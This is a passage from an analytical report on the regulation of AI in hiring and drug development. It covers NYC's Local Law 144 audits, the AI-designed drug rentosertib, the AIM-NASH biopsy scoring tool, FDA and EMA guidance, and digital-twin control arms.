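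How much people rely on AI also depends on the time they have and the difficulty of the task. Cao and Huang (2022) found that people are less likely to rely too much on AI when a task is easy, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's explanations help more when the task is hard. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate because real recruiters work at a similar pace. With half an hour, participants might have formed their own views before comparing them with the AI's recommendations.

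How much expertise would help is less clear. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference in the experiment, but the participants were members of the public, and when asked how much they had, their most common answer was a small amount. A professional recruiter may know which details of a CV predict good work, and so have reason to question a recommendation. She may also have used the same software for two years and stopped questioning it. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters.

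A reviewer makes better choices by following an AI that judges candidates better than she does. This experiment couldn't show such an improvement, because the candidates were equally good and participants already treated them much the same without AI. Wilson sees a "bright side" in the results because people who follow a biased AI should also follow a fair one. But that makes the quality of the recommendation matter more, and a rule that looks only at the person's final choice does little to improve that quality.

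### New York's test of how much a tool counts

New York City regulates hiring software at an earlier stage than the final decision, but only if the software has enough influence on the outcome. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers to screen people with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

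An employer that uses AI only to sift CVs at the start still needs an audit, even if people make every later decision. However, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the audit and notice duties apply only to people who have applied for a specific job. An employer may therefore use AI to search a bank of CVs or decide whom to invite to apply without an audit or notice. The EU's AI Act applies earlier in hiring, since it covers targeted job advertising.

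The weight test is part of the definition of a tool. The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, employers do this only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. When the city was drafting the rule, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) objected that the proposed reading was narrower than the law itself.

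Suppose an employer gives each of 900 applicants a score out of 100, with up to 30 points for an AI rating of the CV, 35 for a relevant degree and 35 for three years' experience. The AI rating has the lowest weight, so the employer could conclude that the law doesn't apply. But if 600 applicants have both the degree and the experience, they all start with 70 points, and the AI rating alone determines which of them get an interview. The weight given to an AI rating is therefore a poor measure of how much it affects the result.

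*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that the law also does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Managers may sincerely believe that they do. Yet the participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant moved by 49 points in one condition, so people's own accounts are poor evidence of how much they relied on AI. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice had a finding about how often banks refused people with low scores, but in New York the employer judges its own practice, and no applicant or researcher can see the figures.

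### Few audits and weak enforcement

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no AI, and others may have decided that people made the real decisions, or put the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because they gave it different weight in their decisions. The researchers call it "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether it has broken the law or isn't covered by it.

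Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A published audit that shows a disparity could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which reach $1,500 a day for each repeated violation. The tools with published audits may therefore look better than the tools in general use. People can study only the published results, just as the drug company can study only the compounds that were not discarded.

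Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting what employers, software vendors and auditors had published up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. The gap is very wide, but it doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because not all of that software ranks or scores people.

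The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum and does not require an employer to act on a bad result. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

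Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the unknown applicants in an audit belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios they examined could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an unlikely extreme, and that the share would be 28% if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

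About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records from actual hiring, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. For tools that score people, the measure under the law is the share of each group that scores above the median. So an employer that interviews the top 20 of 900 applicants learns what share of each group was in the top 450, which may be quite different from the share in the top 20.

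Impact ratios have another limit that better data would not remove. They can reveal unequal treatment of groups, but they were never meant to count errors of omission, such as rejecting a strong candidate. Suppose a tool ignores qualifications and advances 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at random. Its impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, although it has rejected about half of the best candidates.

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. City officials had reviewed published bias audits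 from 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 possible violations, so the city's reviewers had missed things they could have seen.

However, all 32 companies had published an audit, so they had accepted that the law might apply to them. Neither review included employers that had decided it did not. Complaints are unlikely to expose those employers either, because they send applicants no notice.

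Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these bias audits, describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

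That may change under Sam Levine, who became head of the department in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the department has more money and staff. It also advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors could catch missing and careless audits, but they could do less about the employer that gives its AI rating 30 points out of 100, unless the city also changes the weight test.

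### Candidates the reviewer never sees

Local Law 144 applies to AI that removes applicants before a recruiter sees them, provided the hiring decision relies on it heavily enough. The Washington experiment tested a milder use of AI, in which participants could see all five CVs, including those the AI had not recommended. Participants who distrusted the AI could therefore choose differently, and about one in ten did so even when the bias was severe.

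A recruiter whose tool reduces 900 applications to five cannot choose any of the applicants it removed. If the simulated AI had removed the two non-white candidates instead of not recommending them, their chance of an interview for a well-paid job would have fallen from about 55% to zero. Giving the participants more time or training would not have changed that.

The experiment therefore cannot show how many good candidates a filter removes before recruiters see the list. As with the discarded compounds, somebody would have to check a sample of the rejected CVs, ideally recruiters who did not know which CVs the software had removed.

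## Drug candidates chosen by AI

Drug development has much stronger later checks than hiring does, so if later checks can make up for a lack of earlier oversight in any field, they should do so in this one. A new drug normally has to get through laboratory tests, animal studies and three phases of human trials before a regulator will approve it. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 measures the benefit in larger groups.

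Rentosertib is a good drug to follow through this process because AI had a large part in choosing the protein it acts on and in designing the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial, which it describes as the world's first for a drug driven by generative AI.

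### Choosing a protein to attack

Half of untreated patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis die within two to three years, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). At the time, doctors had only two targeted drugs for the disease, both approved in the United States in 2014, and other approaches had failed in patients. Most of the paper's authors work for Insilico, so the paper is the company's own account of how it found rentosertib.

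Insilico first chose a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity the drug would change. It used PandaOmics, an AI platform that it also sells. The scientists gave the platform data on gene activity and other molecular features in tissue from IPF patients. Several methods each ranked genes by how promising they looked as targets. Some used the patient data, some used maps of how proteins interact, and some used the text of publications, clinical trials and grant applications.

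The scientists also set filters before the AI ranked any targets. They limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and asked for targets that were new and that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK came first on the resulting shortlist of five. Limiting the search to kinases was sensible, since chemists have a lot of experience with them, but it excluded proteins from every other family, however strong the evidence for them.

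Ren and colleagues checked their models with a "time machine" approach. They trained the models on data published before a certain date and tested whether the models could predict which targets the drug industry took up afterwards. This test measures agreement with the industry, and many targets that companies take up turn out to be useless. It is another case of the selective labels problem, because a model would lose marks for recommending a target that would have worked but that no company pursued.

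The choice of TNIK counts in the AI's favour. Ren and colleagues say that nobody had studied it as a treatment target in IPF, and that large drug companies can be reluctant to invest in unproven targets. The AI may therefore have found an option that people had left out through caution. The novelty filter helped by ruling out the obvious candidates.

### Designing the molecule

For the second step, Insilico used another AI platform, Chemistry42, which generates molecules to fit a given protein. It relied on published crystal structures of TNIK, which show where the protein's atoms are. The scientists set the program to design molecules for the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the molecule that kinases need to work. They required each design to form a hydrogen bond at a particular spot in the pocket. They also favoured designs that reached into a cavity at the back, because this can make a drug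 less likely to block other kinases.

Chemists then selected some of the designs and tested them. The early ones bound TNIK tightly but would have made poor drugs. They broke down quickly in preparations of human and mouse liver, interfered with liver enzymes that process other medicines, and hardly dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing fixed enough of these problems to produce rentosertib, then code-named INS018_055. It reduced scarring in mice and rats.

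When the team tested rentosertib against a panel of kinases, it inhibited TNIK most strongly. At somewhat higher concentrations, it also inhibited several others, most of which play a part in scarring too. That could make it a better drug, but it also makes the AI harder to judge. Some of the benefit in a successful trial may come from the other kinases, so the result would be clearer evidence for the molecule than for the choice of TNIK.

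The work took about 18 months from the search for a target to the choice of a candidate for formal preclinical testing. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine's post about the drug, says that the company's projects now take 13 months on average to nominate a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry. Even if the company's figures are too favorable, AI has clearly shortened the early part of the process, though the trials still take years.

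### The trials so far

Rentosertib went through a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers and a separate one in China, and Ren and colleagues report that it was safe and tolerable. The phase 2a trial, also in China, enrolled 71 adults with IPF. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design. Researchers randomly assigned patients to four equal groups of about 18. Three groups took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, and patients stayed on their usual medicines.

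The trial's main goal was to test safety. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that it met that goal and that side effects were about equally common in every group. The scoping review mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

The result that attracted attention was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It normally falls as IPF gets worse. Over the 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) adds that the patients' blood levels of several proteins linked to scarring fell, but it still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

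The gap of about 119 mL between the two groups could be due to chance. As a rough calculation, if individual patients' changes had a standard deviation of 200 mL, which is plausible for this measurement, a useless drug tested with 18 people in each group would show an advantage at least this large about 4% of the time. But the trial tested three doses, and the best of three useless doses would look this good about 9% of the time. The trial did show that people can take an AI-designed molecule for 12 weeks without serious trouble, but it can't settle whether TNIK was the right target. McTiernan's statement that it answered the question of whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule therefore goes further than the result supports.

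The phase 3 trial should come much closer to settling whether the drug works. In it, 320 patients at 47 centres in China are to take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. If the groups are equal, chance will affect the comparison about a third as much as it did in phase 2a. The trial is still modest for this disease. AJMC (2025) reported that the phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, a Boehringer Ingelheim drug, enrolled 1,177 patients in 36 countries. The FDA approved that drug for IPF in October 2025. Insilico dosed its first phase 3 patient in September 2026, so full results can't arrive before late 2027 and will probably take longer.

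### How other AI-found drugs have done

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known count of trial results. It covers drugs from companies built around AI, up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 (about 88%) had succeeded, well above the usual industry rate. Four of the ten that had completed phase 2 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

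The two figures are fairly consistent with each other. A drug can pass phase 1 if it is well made, meaning that the body absorbs it and it isn't toxic at the doses tested. To pass phase 2, it also has to act on something that matters in the disease. So AI may already be good at chemistry without being much better than people at choosing targets. But with only ten drugs, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Companies also decide for themselves which drugs to describe as discovered by AI.

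The British company BenevolentAI used AI to choose the target for BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema. In April 2023 the company announced that the ointment had been safe in a phase 2a trial but had not reduced itching or inflammation any better than a placebo. It soon cut about half of its jobs. The trial worked as it should, because it kept an ineffective ointment from being prescribed to patients.

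Rentosertib has succeeded so far, but only by the standards of phase 2. When the phase 2a results came out in 2025, Insilico itself wrote that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet completed clinical testing. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) nevertheless treats the drug's progress as validation of the method behind it. One drug is not enough to validate the method, because readers hear about the candidates that reach patients and seldom about those that a company drops earlier.

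### Where regulators begin to look

The FDA usually first examines a drug closely when a company asks to test it in people. By then the company has chosen the target, discarded the other candidates and finished its first animal studies. The agency's draft guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), starts at a similar point. It proposes a method for judging whether to trust AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to its scope clause, it "does not address" the use of AI in drug discovery. In a footnote, the FDA acknowledges that a drug's life cycle generally includes discovery, but excludes discovery from the term as used in the guidance.

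The draft also excludes AI that companies use for internal efficiency, such as allocating resources, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. McTiernan reports that AI predictions of trial outcomes helped guide rentosertib's clinical development. If a company used such predictions only to decide which of its candidates to fund for a trial, this would seem to count as allocating resources. The company could then drop a promising drug at this stage too without the guidance applying.

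The FDA has not finalised the guidance, as far as public records show, and even a final version would be non-binding. Henderson notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the guidance was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. The US health department's database still listed it as "Draft Guidance" in July 2026.

Leadership changes at the FDA may be slowing progress. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have left. The acting commissioner says that AI remains a priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency's work on AI. But the FDA's drug centre plans more AI guidance. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*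 describes an agenda of 85 documents, with four new topics since February 2026. One of the four is AI software in manufacturing and clinical studies, but none is about drug discovery.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) discusses discovery only briefly in its final reflection paper on AI, published in 2024. It considers the regulatory risk low because a model that performs badly mostly harms the developer. If the model's results become part of the evidence that the company submits, however, the developer should follow the principles for non-clinical studies. EFPIA, the federation of European drug companies, supports this approach.

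For rentosertib, the exception might apply if Insilico sought approval in Europe and cited the PandaOmics ranking as evidence that TNIK drives IPF. The EMA could then expect the company to account for the model and its data. The exception would not apply if Insilico cited only its mouse experiments and trials, even though the model would have had the same effect on which drug the company developed.

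Henderson advises companies not to assume that discovery will stay out of the FDA's scope, because the EMA already includes it and the two agencies are converging. The FDA may add discovery, but there is little sign of that yet. The agencies issued ten joint principles on AI in January 2026, and McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* lists the phases they cover as nonclinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing. According to Henderson, the FDA included discovery in a 2023 discussion paper that drew more than 800 comments, so the agency presumably left discovery out of the 2025 draft on purpose.

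### Why regulators leave discovery alone

The regulators have a strong argument that animal studies and trials test the molecule itself, so the result does not depend on whether a chemist, an algorithm or an accident produced it. Sildenafil, better known as Viagra, began as a treatment for chest pain. Starting with the wrong disease did not matter, because its developers then tested the drug for erectile dysfunction. Regulators have never asked companies to justify the hunch behind a drug, and many of those hunches were surely less sound than a PandaOmics ranking.

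Developers also have good reason to care about the quality of their AI. Ren and colleagues point out that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in phase 2, after years of expensive work. BenevolentAI lost a drug and half its staff. By contrast, a credit scoring company such as SCHUFA loses little when it gives a reliable borrower a low score, and the borrower bears most of the harm.

It is also hard to see what a regulator would do at this stage. Researchers may screen hundreds of millions of molecules for one target, and the FDA doesn't know any better than they do which of the rejected molecules would have worked. If companies had to document every model they tried, small companies would suffer most, and some would explore fewer candidates, so the rule would cause the kind of omissions it was meant to prevent.

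This argument is close to decisive for toxic drugs. It is also fairly good for useless ones, but there the strength of the check depends on the candidates being tested. Suppose a phase 3 trial gives a positive result for 80% of drugs that work and 2.5% of drugs that don't. One AI model supplies 100 candidates, of which ten work, and a worse model supplies 100, of which two work.

| | Ten of 100 candidates work | Two of 100 candidates work |
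|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass one trial | 8 | 1.6 |
| Useless drugs that pass one trial | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| Useless share of those that pass one trial | 22% | 60% |
| Useless share of those that pass two trials | 0.9% | 4.6% |

The trial is equally strict in both columns, but most of the drugs that pass one trial in the second column are useless. Real regulators do better than this because they also look at dose, mechanism and earlier studies. A second trial brings the useless share down to a few per cent, even with the worse model. The table therefore shows that relying on trials to catch useless drugs is safer when the trials are large and there is more than one of them, but it doesn't show that the FDA should inspect AI models used in discovery.

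A drug's failure can also harm patients, although the EMA says it mostly harms the developer. If rentosertib doesn't work, Insilico will lose a lot of money, but some of the trial's 320 patients will have spent a year of a short life expectancy on a useless drug when they might have joined a different trial. IPF is fairly rare, so researchers can't run many trials at once. Ethics committees and regulators protect patients against undue risk in a trial, but they don't compare it with the trials that a better target would have made possible.

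Drug approval is also no check on someone who uses AI to design a harmful molecule and never seeks approval.

### Drugs that never reach a trial

Trials can't correct the mistake of passing over a better target. Suppose the second protein on Insilico's shortlist of five would have led to a better treatment than TNIK. If rentosertib succeeds, the ranking will look excellent, and if it fails, people will blame TNIK or the molecule. The mistake would harm IPF patients, who would never know about it, so the EMA's reasoning about who bears the harm doesn't hold here.

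People made such omissions long before AI. As the case of TNIK suggests, drug companies have probably ignored many good targets because they seemed too risky. AI changes which targets they ignore, and this depends largely on the data.

Data are much better for some diseases than for others. The search that found TNIK needed molecular data from patients' tissue, a scientific literature on fibrosis and published crystal structures of the protein. A disease of poor tropical regions may have few tissue samples and few papers, which makes a model's rankings less reliable. A company that wants a dependable ranking will tend to choose a disease with plenty of data. Some targets are at a disadvantage for the same reason. The risk-tiered framework paper says that the approach behind rentosertib works when the target has one dominant shape that a drug can bind. The approach is harder to apply to proteins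 that keep changing shape. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has eased the shortage of structures, but it can't supply missing patient data.

If most of the tissue a model learns from comes from one population, the model may miss a target that matters mainly in another. A later trial that enrols both groups can show whether the chosen drug works in each, but not whether a different drug would have suited the second group better. The FDA warns in its draft guidance that the size and representativeness of training data can bias a model's results. But the guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, where unrepresentative data could do more lasting damage because there may be no later study to expose it.

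It is hard to say how much of this neglect is due to AI. Companies have always avoided diseases whose patients can't pay, and would do so even with perfect data. AI might even help. Ren and colleagues cite work in which AI found targets where earlier evidence was sparse, and if finding a candidate takes 13 months instead of three years, a charity or public laboratory may be able to afford a search that no company wants to fund.

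Competition is the best protection against omissions, because if one company drops a good target, another may pick it up. But this works only if the companies make different mistakes. In the invented search for compounds, the model missed 60 of the 100 that would have worked. Suppose ten companies ran the same search with models that were equally good but made unrelated mistakes. The chance that all ten would miss a particular working compound is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so on average they would together miss fewer than one of the 100. If all ten models made the same mistakes, they would together miss 60.

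Real companies are somewhere in between. They share a good deal of data and software, because the scientific literature and many protein structures are public and anyone can buy access to PandaOmics. But large companies also have private data from decades of their own experiments, and a novelty filter like the one Insilico used pushes a company away from targets its rivals are already working on. Companies keep their shortlists secret, so outsiders can't measure how much the lists overlap. No regulator collects them, since each choice of target is up to the company. A gap shared by all the lists would not show up in any single application.

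## AI that produces or reads clinical trial evidence

Regulators take much more interest in AI once a drug reaches human trials, because software that measures or predicts patients' results produces part of the evidence for approval. The FDA received more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to its policy web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

AIM-NASH, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies, shows how thorough this oversight can be. In 2025 the EMA and the FDA both qualified it, which neither had done before for an AI tool. Qualification means that drug companies can use a tool for a stated purpose without each having to prove that it works. pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH* reports that the FDA's decision covers any development programme for MASH, a liver disease.

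### How AIM-NASH scores a biopsy

The disease is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), formerly called NASH, in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Trials usually measure a drug's effect by comparing small samples of liver tissue taken before and after treatment. A pathologist scores each sample for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), "ballooning", or swelling of damaged cells (0 to 2), and scarring (0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis). A typical trial admits only patients who score at least four points in total for fat, inflammation and ballooning, with at least one point for each. Trials often count a one-stage improvement in scarring as a success.

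Pathologists often disagree about these scores. In one comparison in the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), pairs of pathologists gave a slide the same scarring score 62% of the time and the same inflammation score 45% of the time. So whether a patient enters a trial, or counts as improved at the end, can depend on who reads the slide.

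PathAI, a Boston company, built AIM-NASH in two stages. It first trained neural networks to label every pixel of a scanned slide as a category such as fat or scar tissue, using 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. It then used scores from ten pathologists to train a second set of networks to score the labelled images. These networks also estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, which the finished program leaves out.

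In a trial, a pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks at the slide, and accepts or rejects the program's scores. If a score differs from the pathologist's own by two points or more, a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score stands.

### What PathAI had to show

PathAI tested the program on slides from trials that it had not used for training. The main test used 1,501 cases from trials of three drugs. For each case, two expert pathologists set a reference score, and a third broke ties. PathAI then measured how well other pathologists' scores matched the reference with and without the program.

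The table reports results as weighted kappas. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and near misses count as partial agreement.

| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

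PathAI had to show that pathologists' agreement with a reference set by experts was at most 0.1 lower with the program than without it. The program met this standard on all four features and clearly improved agreement on inflammation and ballooning. It made almost no difference for scarring, which matters most to patients' survival. None of the agreement scores is close to 1, but the experts who set the reference also disagree with each other, so even a perfect reader would score below 1.

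Some of the smaller tests went less well. When three sites scanned the same slides, the program's scores matched 85% to 91% of the time. PathAI had hoped to show a rate above 85% for every feature, but showed this statistically only for ballooning. The program always gives the same image the same score, so the variation came from the scanning. PathAI also tested the coloured highlights that show pathologists where to look, and these formally failed for ballooning. The European Medicines Agency still accepted the tool, partly because unaided pathologists are even less consistent and find ballooning especially hard to identify. That judgement seems reasonable, and outsiders can assess it because the agency published both the failures and the successes.

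The test cases also included few patients with mild disease, and fewer than 1% had no scarring, because MASH trials mostly enrol sicker people. Compared with unaided pathologists, those using AIM-NASH were about nine percentage points better at recognising stage 2 or 3 scarring, which many trials look for, and about nine points worse at ruling it out. Trials using the program would therefore admit more patients who don't qualify but wrongly turn away fewer who do.

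### What the regulators accepted

PathAI first met with the FDA about AIM-NASH in January 2020, according to a history that PathAI gave the EMA. The EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, and the FDA (2025) announced its decision on 8 December. Both agencies accepted the tool as an aid to a pathologist, not as a replacement. One pathologist using it can now do the work of a panel of three.

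The EMA's opinion covers only the current, "locked" version of the program and one model of slide scanner. A company that uses the program must report any later changes to it, even minor ones, when applying for drug approval, and major changes might require a new qualification. The agency also advises companies to check whether using the program's scores instead of the pathologists' for rejected slides changes a drug's apparent effect. It acknowledges that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to manage AI models whose performance declines over time.

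### How much the pathologist can change

The rule about two-point differences leaves pathologists less control than the FDA suggests when it says they are "fully responsible for final interpretation". A pathologist who sees stage 2 scarring where the program gives stage 3 is expected to accept the 3, even though many trials count a one-stage improvement as success. In the main test, pathologists differed from the program by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%.

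PathAI has a good reason for the rule, because if pathologists could correct every one-point difference, their inconsistency would return and the program would achieve little. But the rule also means the pathologist is mainly there to catch unusable samples, other diseases and gross errors. The table supports this, since the program's scores match the experts' scores almost equally well with or without a pathologist's review.

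Pathologists who use the program also agree with each other almost perfectly. On a small set of about 80 slides, their kappas ranged from 0.906 to 1, while those of unaided pathologists were far lower. The program is meant to produce this consistency, but the consistency also removes a safeguard. On a panel of three, two pathologists can usually outvote the third's odd habit, whereas an error in the program affects every slide of the same kind in every trial that uses it.

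### A trial with two different results

WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial in 457 patients with cirrhosis caused by MASH, shows how much the reading of biopsies can affect a trial's results. It mainly compared a three-drug combination with a placebo. ConsultantLive's *WAYFIND* reports that, when pathologists read the slides, scarring improved without the disease otherwise worsening in 13.7% of patients on the combination and 8.3% on placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference. In PathAI's analysis, the figures were 21.0% and 6.0%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one in 900 trials.

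The percentages fit groups of about 124 patients on the combination and 84 on placebo. With groups of that size, the pathologists would have counted 17 improved patients on the combination and 7 on placebo, and PathAI's analysis would have given 26 and 5. The net difference of nine more improved patients on the combination and two fewer on placebo turned a failed trial into an apparent success.

PathAI's *A New Path Forward* argues that the trial would have met its main goal if its design had included the program. This argument has a sound statistical basis. When readers don't know who received the drug, their random mistakes affect both groups and usually make a real difference harder to detect, so a more consistent reading can reveal an effect that a noisier one hides.

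But consistency does not protect against an error that depends on the drug. If a drug cleared fat from the liver and this made the program score the same scars lower, the drug would seem to reduce scarring when it hadn't. There is no evidence that this happened in WAYFIND, but the comparison of the two readings can't rule it out. Letting a company choose between readings after seeing both would also be wrong, since that would give a useless drug two chances to succeed. Companies avoid this problem by committing to one method before the trial.

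The European Medicines Agency looked at five earlier trials that PathAI had rescored with the program alone. In one, a drug's effect became statistically significant only with the program's scores. In another, a trial of semaglutide, the benefit rose more clearly with the dose, but the lower doses looked less effective than they had in the original scoring. Because the changes went in both directions, the agency saw no sign of systematic bias. Five trials is a small sample, but rescoring them gives more direct evidence than measuring the program's agreement with experts, because it shows how the program affects a trial's conclusion.

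These errors are also easier to correct than the omissions in drug discovery. Other pathologists can reread the slides after a trial, including those from patients who were turned away. In the United States, companies can use biopsy results to get accelerated approval, but they must then confirm that the drug benefits patients.

### The FDA's seven steps

AIM-NASH went through a special procedure for tools that many companies will share. For other AI evidence, the FDA proposes a seven-step method in the draft guidance that excludes drug discovery. The guidance illustrates the first three steps with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from medical details and laboratory results, so that it can send low-risk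 participants home.

In step 1, the company defines the question of which participants can safely go without hospital monitoring. In step 2, it describes the model's context of use. Here the model sorts participants into low and high risk, and that alone determines where they are monitored.

In step 3, the company assesses model risk by combining two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence. "Decision consequence" is the severity and likelihood of harm from a wrong decision. For Drug A, influence is high because the model's output alone determines the decision, and consequence is high because someone could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The overall risk is therefore high.

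In a second example, an AI camera system checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

In the remaining steps, the company plans how to show that the model is credible (step 4), carries out the plan (step 5), reports the results and any departures from the plan (step 6), and decides with the FDA whether the model is good enough (step 7). A high-risk model has to meet stricter standards. The plan should describe the model, its training data and its performance on separate test data, with the margins of error.

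This could be difficult for Drug A. If earlier trials included 300 people whom the model would have called low-risk, and none had the reaction, the true rate among such people could still be about 1%. To be reasonably sure the rate was below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 such people with no reactions, and few companies have that many at this stage.

If the model falls short, the company can improve it, test it more thoroughly, add safety measures, reduce its influence by adding other evidence, or drop it. For Drug A, the company might give everyone a blood test six hours after the dose and send home only those with normal results. The test would reduce the model's influence by providing new information.

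Adding a human reviewer may reduce the model's influence much less. A doctor who sees only the model's prediction and the data behind it might approve nearly everything, much as pathologists left most of AIM-NASH's scores unchanged. The draft partly addresses this by asking companies to test the "human-AI team". Companies should also test the model alone, as PathAI did, to find out how much the person contributes.

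### Predicting how patients would do on a placebo

Digital twins are a harder case because the AI produces data about something that never happened. A digital twin is a prediction of how a particular trial participant would have done without the new drug. Developers train the model on patients who received a placebo or usual care in earlier trials, then give it details recorded about each new participant before treatment.

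The safer way to use the predictions is as a statistical adjustment in an ordinary randomised trial. Patients vary a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with the drug, and this variation makes its effect hard to see. If the model predicts some of the variation, statisticians can remove that part. With a correlation of r between predicted and actual outcomes, the remaining variance is

1 − r²

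times the original. With r = 0.5, this is 75%, so a trial that needed 400 patients in two equal groups now needs 300. If the company keeps 200 patients on the drug and takes the whole saving from the control group, it can cut that group from 200 to 120. Fewer patients then receive a placebo, which helps with recruitment when a disease is serious.

A bad model does little harm to the comparison between groups. If it predicts outcomes that are five points too good, it does so in both groups, and the error cancels out. The main danger is that the trial will be too small. If the company plans for r = 0.5 and the true figure is 0.2, the trial with 120 controls has about a 70% chance of detecting a real effect, instead of the intended 80%, and the company might abandon a drug that works.

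In September 2022, the EMA accepted a method of this kind, PROCOVA, from the US company Unlearn.AI. The agency's opinion covers phase 2 and 3 trials whose main outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a test score. The FDA's 2023 guidance on randomised trials also allows statisticians to adjust for characteristics recorded before treatment that predict the outcome, but this is general statistical advice and not an endorsement of digital twins.

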